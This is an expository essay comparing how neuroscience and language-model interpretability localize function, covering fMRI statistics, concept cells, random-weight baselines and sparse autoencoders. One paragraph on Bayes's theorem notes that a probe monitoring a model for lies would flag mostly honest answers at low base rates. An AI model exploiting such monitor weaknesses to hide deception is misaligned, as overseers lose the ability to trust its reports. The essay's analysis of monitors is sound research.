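Kanwisher and colleagues controlled what people saw and measured how the brain responded. Many researchers have reasoned in the other direction, inferring from activity in a region what a person was thinking or feeling. In *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes a 2007 report that people who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at pictures of him, "evidenced by increased activity in the insula". But the insula is active in many tasks, most of which don't involve disgust.

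Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, worked out how much such an inference is worth, using a database of published scans. Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5 percent). Suppose a researcher thinks beforehand that a task is as likely as not to involve language, then sees activity in Broca's area. By Bayes's theorem,

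*P*(language | active) = (0.19 × 0.5) / (0.19 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The scan has raised the probability from 50 to 69 percent, which is some evidence but not much. The result also depends on the starting probability, and only 27 percent of the comparisons in the database involved language. Of the 365 comparisons that activated Broca's area, 166 (45 percent) involved language, so someone who always inferred language from this activity would have been wrong more often than right. The inference is stronger for a more selective region. If a region were active in 80 percent of tasks with faces and 5 percent of others, the same calculation from even odds would give a 94 percent probability that the task involved faces.

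The same arithmetic applies to any probe used to monitor a language model. Suppose a probe for lying flags 90 percent of lies and 2 percent of honest answers, and one answer in a hundred is a lie. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag 90 lies and 198 honest answers, so fewer than a third of the flagged answers are lies.

### Choosing and measuring with the same data

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Neither measurement is reliable enough for that. If repeated scans of the same people correlate at about 0.7, and repeated questionnaires at about 0.8, the highest correlation one should expect between the two is

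√(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.75

even if the underlying traits match perfectly.

The researchers had often calculated a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation of those. With 16 participants, a voxel passes a threshold of *p* < 0.001 only if its correlation is at least 0.74 in either direction. In 10,000 voxels of pure noise, about ten will pass, and a researcher who averages the positive ones will report a correlation of at least 0.74 when no real correlation exists. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 54 percent of the studies that Vul's team surveyed had used this method. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one set of scans to choose the voxels and another to measure the correlation.

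Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, thought Vul and colleagues' criticism was overstated and unfair to sound methods. A properly corrected search can still show that a correlation exists, even though it exaggerates the correlation's size. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples and strict thresholds. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 16 people can detect it at *p* < 0.001 only when the measured correlation is, by chance, more than twice as large. Yarkoni's simulations suggested that the inflation might be even worse than Vul and colleagues had thought.

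### The dead salmon and the faulty clusters

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which was then common. About eight voxels should pass by chance. Sixteen passed, and several of them formed a small cluster inside the salmon's brain. None passed after they corrected for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of voxels, so each voxel would have to reach about *p* < 0.000006.

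That correction is so strict that it can hide real activity, so many researchers test clusters of neighbouring voxels instead. The software keeps every voxel above a fairly low threshold, then tests whether any group of adjacent remaining voxels is too large to be explained by chance. The size cutoff depends on an assumption about how similar the noise is in voxels at different distances. Standard programs assumed that this similarity falls off along a bell curve. In real scans, it persists over longer distances, so noise produces bigger clusters than the programs' calculations allowed for.

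Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson measured the consequences in 2016. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, drew random groups from them and analysed the groups as if they had been doing a task. Only 5 percent of these analyses should have produced a significant cluster, but with some common settings up to 70 percent did. The error rate was much lower when the first threshold was 0.001 instead of 0.01. A permutation test, which estimates how large chance clusters are by repeatedly shuffling the data, mostly kept the rate close to 5 percent. The researchers first suggested that some 40,000 studies were in doubt, but later withdrew that number. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 studies were most exposed to the problem.

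### Many teams, few participants

Even without an outright error, an analysis involves dozens of choices. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making gambles, and asked each team to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 percent of teams found a significant effect, and for three others only about 6 percent did. For the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended heavily on which team had published. Most teams' maps were similar before they applied a threshold, so much of the disagreement came from where they drew the line between active and inactive voxels and how they marked the boundaries of a region.

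Small samples are a particular problem for studies that compare people with one another. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues combined data from about 50,000 people to measure how strongly features of the brain, such as the thickness of the cortex, correlate with traits such as intelligence. The typical correlation was about 0.01, and the largest they could replicate was 0.16. The median imaging study had about 25 participants. With so few, chance alone can move a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two studies can easily reach opposite conclusions. Marek's figures don't cast doubt on the face area, because Kanwisher and colleagues compared each person's responses to faces and objects, a large difference that they could measure many times in one brain.

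### How a threshold makes activity look local

In 2024 Stephanie Noble and colleagues argued that these practices have biased imaging towards localization. A map that shows only the strongest effects can make widespread activity look local. Suppose a task activates all 100 regions measured. In ten of them the effect is 5 times its standard error, and in the other 90 it equals its standard error. With a threshold of 3.1 standard errors, or about *p* < 0.001, the map will show about 11 active regions, including nearly all of the ten strong ones but only one or two of the weak ones. With 16 times as many participants, the standard errors will be a quarter as large, and the map will show about 83 regions at the same threshold.

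A 2012 experiment suggests that real brains can behave like this. Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues scanned three people about 100 times each while they did a simple visual task. After averaging all the scans and allowing for responses of unusual shape, the researchers found signals that followed the timing of the task in more than 95 percent of the brain.

This evidence refutes the idea that blank areas on a map do nothing, but a function can still be localized in the comparative sense, depending much more on the ten strong regions than on the other 90. Some of the widespread signal may also reflect alertness or eye and finger movements, which accompany almost any task. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to publish the size of the effect everywhere, including in voxels that miss the threshold.

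The teams behind the main programs for analyzing brain scans corrected their methods or advised stricter thresholds, and in 2016 a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping published guidelines for reporting analyses and sharing data. Researchers can now deposit whole maps in public archives and prepare their scans with a standard, openly available program. More of them register their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, and large projects such as UK Biobank provide scans of tens of thousands of people. These reforms help researchers tell whether a signal is real, but not whether the brain uses it.

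### What a probe can read

Probing a language model is roughly like Haxby's pattern analysis of the brain. Applying a probe to every layer shows where a property, such as whether a word is a noun, can be read.

A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control that gives each word an arbitrary label, so "cat" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe with a hidden layer predicted the labels almost as well as it identified nouns and verbs. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add up the model's activity, identified nouns and verbs about as well but was much worse at the arbitrary labels, so its success with nouns and verbs is better evidence of what the model represents.

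Even a linear probe can read information that the model does not use. The small network that illustrated the subspace illusion had a neuron that always indicated the right city, but nothing later in the network used it. A probe on that neuron would be perfectly accurate. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained language models on a task for which certain grammatical properties, such as the tense of a verb, were useless, and found that probes could often read those properties anyway. One reason is that a model has to keep words distinct to process them, and a probe can recover many properties from the words alone.

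A researcher can check whether the model uses a property by erasing the directions that a probe relies on and seeing whether the model's output changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this test in 2021 and found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much erasing it affected the model. The test has the weaknesses of any ablation, but it does measure the model's behaviour instead of the probe's.

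### A dead salmon made of numbers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, applies Bennett's demonstration to BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers replaced all of BERT's trained weights with random numbers, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activity over each sentence. They then looked for correlations between this activity and whether the review was positive. Several were statistically significant without a correction for the number of tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, although the randomized network had learned nothing.

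The correlations, like the salmon's active voxels, are chance results that a standard correction should remove, according to the paper. The probe's success is more interesting because it has a systematic cause. Even a random network consistently turns "wonderful" into one list of numbers and "dreadful" into another, so a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which lists go with praise. The probe, rather than the network, links the information already in the words to sentiment.

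The paper separates four ways an explanation of a model can fail. Estimation error means the result depends on chance, such as which texts or random starting values a researcher used. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction but the model represents the property in a more complicated way. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the many circuits that computed XOR. The fourth is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what they claim, such as showing that information can be read from a model and claiming that the model uses it. The random BERT example involves both estimation error and this mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four because collecting more data of the same kind does not fix it.

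### Comparing a model with random versions of itself

The paper's remedy for false discoveries is a null model. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network, then on *B* copies with random weights. If *k* of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach *p* < 0.05 if none matches.

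The choice of baseline can change where a property seems to be. Probes for parts of speech beat a simple guess at every layer of BERT, but only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, much of which a random network preserves from the words themselves. Comparing BERT with the random copies isolates what training added, which is usually what researchers mean when they say that a model has learned grammar in its middle layers.

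For sentiment, no layer of the trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies, though the later layers came closer. This doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment, because the test used only a linear probe on the average activity over each sentence. Another way of reading the activity might have shown a clearer difference.

A third test produced a positive result. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could read the location of places from a language model's activity. The Dead Salmons team repeated one of their experiments on a small open model, Pythia-160m, keeping the trained list of numbers for each token but randomising the layers above. A probe using only those lists accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude, perhaps because places near each other tend to appear in similar texts. After the random layers, the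 figure fell to about 38 percent. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the end of the model the difference from the random copies was far too large to be chance. So the model builds up information about places as it processes their names, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Other null models are useful for other questions. Randomising a single layer tests whether that layer matters, and a partly trained version of the model can show when a property appeared. Rotating the activity at random preserves the distances between patterns but mixes the neurons together. A linear probe that uses a whole layer should do about as well after the rotation, so the comparison is useless for that kind of probe, but it is a good test of a claim about one neuron. If a property can be read from the best neuron in the real model no better than from the best one after a random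 rotation, nothing is special about the neurons as units, even if the property is easy to read from the whole layer.

Interpretability researchers can compare a trained model with an untrained copy, which neuroscientists cannot do with a patient's brain. The paper still calls this check "a low bar". A property that passes is related to training, but the model may not use it.

### Plausible features in random models

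The same test applies to sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a few active features out of a large set. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of the same models. They had another language model write an explanation of each feature from texts in which it was active, and tested whether the explanation could be used to recognise where the feature was active in other examples. Researchers commonly treat a high score on this explanation test as a sign that a feature is meaningful.

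In the larger models, features from random copies scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. This suggests that the random models' features were mostly tracking particular words. Such a feature, for example one active only on "Tuesday", is easy to explain even if the model has learned nothing about the word.

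Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. The number of tokens is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a feature could respond to many unrelated words. But the difference shows that the autoencoders were finding something in trained models that the usual scores did not reflect.

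The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later title describes a failure of the scores, which is closer to what the experiment supports. Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanation scores did distinguish the two in models with a single layer, and the gap in Heap's study was wider in the smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because a particular concept in language is usually rare, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare.

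*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. On several standard tests, including interpretability and editing the model's behaviour, these autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones. Chance also affects which features a normal autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only 30 percent of the features were shared. A researcher who finds a feature for the Eiffel Tower should therefore check whether it reappears with different starting values before calling it part of the model, just as an imaging researcher would check whether a cluster of voxels appears in a second group of people.

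## Single cells, single neurons and the choice of unit

A brain scan cannot show what any one nerve cell does. To record single cells, researchers have to put fine wires into the brain. In people, they usually do this only when surgeons are already implanting electrodes in a patient with epilepsy.

### Cells that respond to one person

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight such patients. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, part of which Scoville had removed from H.M. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which pictures made a cell fire. Later they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made a cell fire.

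One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and barely or not at all for 80 other pictures. In another patient, a cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other images of Catwoman. A third recording showed firing for the Sydney Opera House and also for the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The firing seemed to depend on who or what the patient thought was in the picture, rather than on shapes or colours.

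The team recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were groups of cells whose signals the software could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Only eight responded selectively both to pictures of a person or object and to the written name.

Such a code, in which each cell is silent for most things, is usually called *sparse*. Some people went further and compared these cells to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical cell that fires only for one's grandmother. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that one cell holds one concept. Some of their units responded to two different people, and a half-hour session covering about 14 people or things can test very few of the possibilities. They also argued that if a cell responded to only one person, they would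 have been unlikely to find that person so quickly.

A rough calculation supports this last argument. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and each cell responds to exactly one. The 94 pictures in a first session would then include a given cell's preferred subject less than 1 percent of the time. At that rate, with about 47 units per session, the researchers should have found a responsive unit in fewer than half of the sessions. They found about six per session on average. Showing familiar faces and recording some cells in groups would raise the expected number somewhat.

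Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, report an estimate that fewer than a million of the region's roughly one billion cells take part in representing any one concept, and that each cell responds to between 50 and 150 people or objects. Both figures are upper limits, because the pictures showed things that mattered to the patient, which makes responses more likely, and because a session with 100 pictures will usually miss cells that respond to very few things. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. It points out that any of the silent units might have qualified if the researchers had shown the right concept. By the same reasoning, a unit that responded to one picture might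 also have responded to others that the researchers didn't show.

When a cell responds to two things, they are often related. Rey and colleagues mention cells that responded to both Aniston and her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, and others that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. But neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things. A single wire picked up one cell that fired for Vladimir Putin and another that fired for the Taj Mahal. A small share of cells may represent Putin, but they are scattered among cells that represent other things, so a surgeon could not cut out a "Putin area".

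*The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother cell, treats concept cells as a form of sparse coding by groups of cells. A commentary on the paper replies that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same, because researchers define both as cells that respond to one thing whether a person sees it or hears its name. The definitions may match, but that does not show that any cell responds to only one thing. The recordings also do not show that a person needs these cells to recognise Jennifer Aniston. People who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures normally, and Rey and colleagues think the cells help to form and recall memories.

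### Cells that respond to mixtures

Many cells have no such obvious subject. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes, in monkeys that had to remember a sequence of pictures. Cells there showed mixed selectivity, meaning that they responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular version of the task. When the team altered the data so that no single cell distinguished a given aspect of the task on average, they could still read that aspect from the whole group of cells.

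Mixing can make a group of cells more useful. Suppose one cell has the value *x*, which is 1 for a picture of a cup and 0 for a flower, and another has the value *y*, which is 1 in a recall task and 0 in a recognition task. A later cell should fire only when exactly one of the two is 1. It multiplies *x* by a weight *a* and *y* by a weight *b*, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *θ*. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *θ*, and the cell wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

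A third cell that fires only when both are 1, with the value *xy*, solves the problem, because

*x* + *y* − 2*xy*

equals 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. A cell that merely added *x* and *y* would not help, since the later cell can already do that itself. The useful kind of mixing is therefore nonlinear, meaning that the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts. Rigotti and colleagues found that the variety of these response patterns collapsed on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the mixing helps with the task, though the same lapse of attention could have caused both the collapse and the mistakes.

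According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the strength of each ingredient varies from cell to cell, so cells form a continuous range instead of separate types. A very selective cell could then be one extreme of that range. The two findings are compatible in any case, because they come from different parts of the brain and very different tasks.

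### A map of the whole mouse brain

Most recordings cover only a few areas, which researchers choose because they expect to find something there. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of laboratories in Europe and the United States, tried to avoid this by placing probes on a grid across the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, covering 279 brain areas. The researchers recorded 621,733 units, of which 75,708 met their standards for a single, well-isolated cell.

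In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct choice earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a delay. The researchers looked for activity related to the side of the patch, the mouse's choice, the feedback and the movement of the wheel. Recordings drift slowly, which can create false correlations with anything else that changes slowly, so the researchers compared some of their results with those for made-up sequences of trials that the mouse had never seen.

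Feedback affected activity almost everywhere, and wheel speed could be read from activity in 163 of the 201 areas in the main analysis. Signals about the upcoming choice were also widespread, and strongest in the midbrain and hindbrain. Much of the response to reward may reflect licking, since it had a rhythm of about ten cycles per second that closely matched tongue movements.

The patch had a more limited effect. Activity that distinguished left from right appeared in the visual thalamus, a relay station for signals from the eyes, after about 34 milliseconds, and in the primary visual cortex after about 42. It reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 milliseconds or more. When the researchers tested cells one at a time and held the other variables constant, only 0.5 percent responded to the side of the patch, compared with 4 percent for choice. Even in visual areas, no more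 than about 10 percent did, perhaps because many cells there respond to other parts of the visual field. But when the researchers combined the activity of all the cells in each area, they could distinguish left from right in 104 areas.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems supports a behaviour. Recordings alone don't justify so strong a conclusion, because a signal about the choice could reach an area as a copy of a command sent elsewhere. They also cite studies in which silencing areas with such signals barely changed behaviour. Widespread signals can also be unequal. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 50,000 mouse neurons and found that movement-related signals differed between areas and were stronger in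 those closer to the muscles.

### Three features in two neurons

Interpretability researchers also began with single neurons, but found that many neurons in models respond to several unrelated things, as many cells in brains do (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Attention heads have the same problem, and some information seems to be spread over several layers. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction.

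A network with two neurons can represent three features in this way. For simplicity, let the neurons take negative values, and let each feature produce this activity when it is active alone:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. We read a feature by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the results, and setting any negative total to zero. If the text is about chess, the total for chess is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The totals for Paris and Tuesday are both −0.5, so they become zero. All three features can be read perfectly, although no neuron is specific to chess or Tuesday.

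Features interfere with each other when they are active together. If Paris and chess are both active, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are active, the activity is (0, 0) and none of them can be read. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active at the same time. If each of the three is independently active in 1 percent of texts, only about 1 percent of the texts with any active feature have more than one.

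Ablating single neurons in this network gives misleading results. Setting neuron 1 to zero erases Paris but only weakens chess and Tuesday, from 1 to 0.75. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves Paris intact but makes chess and Tuesday indistinguishable. A researcher might conclude that neuron 1 stores Paris and that neuron 2 stores both chess and the days of the week. Removing the direction for chess would also affect Paris and Tuesday, because the three directions overlap.

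### How a sparse autoencoder re-describes activity

Researchers cannot look up a real model's feature directions in a table like this one, so they use a sparse autoencoder to search for them. It takes a layer's activity *x* and calculates a much longer list of feature values *z*, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activity from those values:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)  and  *x̂* = *W*𝒹*z* + *b*𝒹

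The grids *W*ₑ and *W*𝒹 and the lists *b*ₑ and *b*𝒹 are learned, and *f* sets low values to zero. Each column of *W*𝒹 is the direction of one feature. In its standard form, training makes the following total as small as possible, averaged over many texts:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*zⱼ*|

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is a penalty on active features, and *λ* controls its strength. In the network with two neurons, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions for Paris, chess and Tuesday, and rebuild the activity exactly whenever only one of them was active.

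*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which represents each token with 2,304 numbers. A fact about Paris might affect nearly all of those numbers and still appear as a single feature. Switching the unit from numbers to features would then turn a distributed fact into a localized one without changing the model. The complexity moves into the dictionary (the learned set of features), where describing that one feature takes 2,304 numbers.

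Anyone can make a property look localized by treating the direction that represents it as a unit. An autoencoder's features are better evidence of localization, because its training doesn't depend on which property the researcher is studying. The features would be the model's own units if the model also computed with them, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

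If a model had one natural set of features, larger autoencoders should add the features that smaller ones missed and keep the rest unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some features in larger autoencoders are new, while others resemble features in smaller ones. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions and found that it could break features down further. In one example, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They call the choice of autoencoder size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task, but they leave open whether a natural set of units exists.

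The number of features an autoencoder may use at once also affects what those features represent. Suppose Paris and France have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and usually occur together, so the activity is usually (1, 1). If the autoencoder may use only one feature at a time, a feature for Paris would miss France's contribution, and a feature for France would miss Paris's. A single feature pointing halfway between the two rebuilds the activity perfectly, but it represents neither Paris nor France. In 2025 David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found that autoencoders mix related features when the limit is too low and can also produce mixed features when it is too high.

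The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text it is trained on. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. They also report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features had left out information needed to predict text well.

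### Random directions as a baseline

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, in a space of 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activity, but one of these recovered only three features. The fourth kind, which allows a fixed number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth kind recovered 43 percent and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones.

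An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activity well from the wrong features. But the artificial test may be harder than the real problem in one respect. Random directions overlap more in the test's 100 dimensions than in the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma layer, so the 20 active features interfere with one another more.

In the paper's tests on Gemma, the partly random autoencoder closest to normal training let each feature's direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version, and did as well or better at editing facts. These results are weaker evidence against the value of training than they seem, because 37 degrees is a long way in a space with thousands of dimensions and leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the directions could not move at all, the autoencoder's editing score fell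 from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Another fully frozen version explained 58 percent of the variation in activity, compared with 85 percent after normal training.

Training therefore improves the features, even if common tests barely detect some of the improvement. The paper presents its results as a criticism of those tests rather than a rejection of autoencoders.

### Interventions that work

The best evidence for features comes from changing them. In the editing test, researchers take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the feature values for Paris with those for Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. Edits using the better autoencoders often succeed, which shows that their features can separate a city's country from its language.

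A more demanding experiment changed a step in the middle of a calculation. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a group of features that represented Texas, using a method related to sparse autoencoders. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This answer was predictable from what the features were thought to represent, and nobody had trained the edit to produce it, so it is better evidence than the result of an edit optimised to give a particular answer. Researchers have also changed a model's apparent personality by adjusting features.

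Such experiments show that some features influence behaviour in a specific way, but those features may not be the only good units, because a different dictionary might allow the same change. The editing test is particularly weak evidence on this point because researchers train a procedure to choose which of the thousands of features to replace. With that much choice, even frozen random directions gave moderately good edits. Wang and Veitch had found the same problem with random attention heads.

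Single features can also be the wrong kind of unit. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts need more than one dimension. Some models, for example, arrange the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction can represent. But a single feature can also work very well. One distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the official labels of a widely used test.

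### Naming the unit

In the network with two neurons, the statement "chess has a unit of its own" is false if the units are neurons and true if they are directions. A claim that something is localized is therefore true or false only relative to a unit, and researchers can test it once they name one. This applies to claims about "knowledge neurons", which take the neuron as the unit for storing facts. Percentages also depend on the unit, so 1 percent of a model's attention heads is not comparable to 1 percent of its features. An ability that needs hundreds of heads could correspond to a single direction, if all those heads contribute to that direction.

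Neuroscientists have argued for more than a century about how to divide the cortex. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann drew borders where the arrangement of cells changed, and numbered his areas up to 52. Oskar and Cécile Vogt studied the nerve fibres instead and arrived at about 200 areas. In 1946 Lashley and George Clark examined the brains of spider monkeys and argued that many of the finer divisions were unreliable. The choice of map can change the description of a patient's injury. Broca's area covers two of Brodmann's areas, 44 at the back and 45 at the front. Lelong's stroke damaged the back and spared the front, so it can be described as partial damage to Broca's area or as damage to area 44 but not area 45.

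Brain areas may not be the best units for every question. Salimian, Grier and Kaufman trained mice to reach for 15 targets and recorded cells across five regions of the cortex involved in touch and movement (*Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders*, 2026). They found overlapping groups of cells with similar activity that crossed the borders between areas. A map of areas would split such a group, and a study of single cells could miss it.

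In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues divided each hemisphere of the human cortex into 180 areas, using scans of its structure, connections and activity. They looked for borders where more than one of these measures changed, so that no border depended on a single method. Interpretability researchers could set a similar standard by requiring that a feature reappear when training uses different starting values and dictionary sizes, and that changing the feature have the predicted effect. Most of the features that Paulo and Belrose studied would not meet this standard, because they did not reappear when the starting values changed.

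## Where a memory or a fact is stored

When Lashley searched for the trace of a maze habit, he could not tell which cells had taken part in learning it, so he had to guess where to cut. Neuroscientists can now mark the cells that are active while a mouse learns something and reactivate them later. Interpretability researchers have tried the equivalent with facts in language models, by finding the activity that produces an answer and rewriting the weights behind it.

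### Switching a memory on

In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues at MIT genetically altered mice so that very active nerve cells would start making a light-sensitive protein. Blue light would then make those cells fire. A drug in the mice's food prevented cells from starting to make the protein, so the researchers could choose when to mark active cells by withholding the drug.

The researchers withheld the drug, put each mouse in a box and gave it mild shocks to the feet. This marked the cells that were active at the time, a small share of those in the dentate gyrus, which is part of the hippocampus. In a different box, where they had not been shocked, the mice moved about normally until light from an implanted fibre reactivated the marked cells. Then they froze, as frightened mice do. A control group also received shocks, but the researchers had marked the cells that were active in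 a harmless box, and light did not make these mice freeze. The freezing therefore depended on which cells fired, not just on stimulating the dentate gyrus of a mouse that had learned to be afraid.

A year later Ramirez, Liu and colleagues created a false memory in mice. They marked the cells that were active while the mice were in a safe box, then reactivated those cells while the mice received shocks in another box. The mice later froze in the safe box, where nothing had hurt them, but not in a third, unfamiliar box. The same procedure failed when the researchers marked cells in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. Unlike Penfield, they knew what their subjects had experienced. But they measured only fear, and a mouse can be afraid without recalling a particular place.

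Killing cells has provided evidence that particular cells are necessary for a memory. In 2009 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues raised the level of a protein in some cells of the mouse amygdala, a region involved in fear, which made those cells more likely to take part in a new memory. After the mice had learned to fear a tone, the researchers killed those cells, and the mice largely stopped freezing at the tone. Killing a similar number of random cells had no such effect.

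All of this causal evidence concerns the firing of cells, but a memory that lasts for months presumably depends on the connections between cells, the brain's nearest counterpart to a model's weights. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues taught rats to fear stimulation of the nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala. A slow train of light pulses, a pattern known to weaken connections, abolished the fear, and a fast train, known to strengthen them, brought it back. This comes close to localization in the editable sense, but the pulses acted on all the stimulated fibres, so they could not have changed one memory without affecting another that used the same fibres.

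### One memory in many regions

Richard Semon, the German zoologist who coined the word "engram" in 1904, expected everything an experience excites in the brain to leave a single connected trace. Most engram studies have examined one region at a time, according to *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research*. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, tested Semon's idea on mice that had learned to fear a box. They searched 247 brain regions for cells that had been active during learning, and judged 117 likely to hold part of the trace. Reactivating marked cells in several regions at once made the mice freeze more than reactivating those in a single region.

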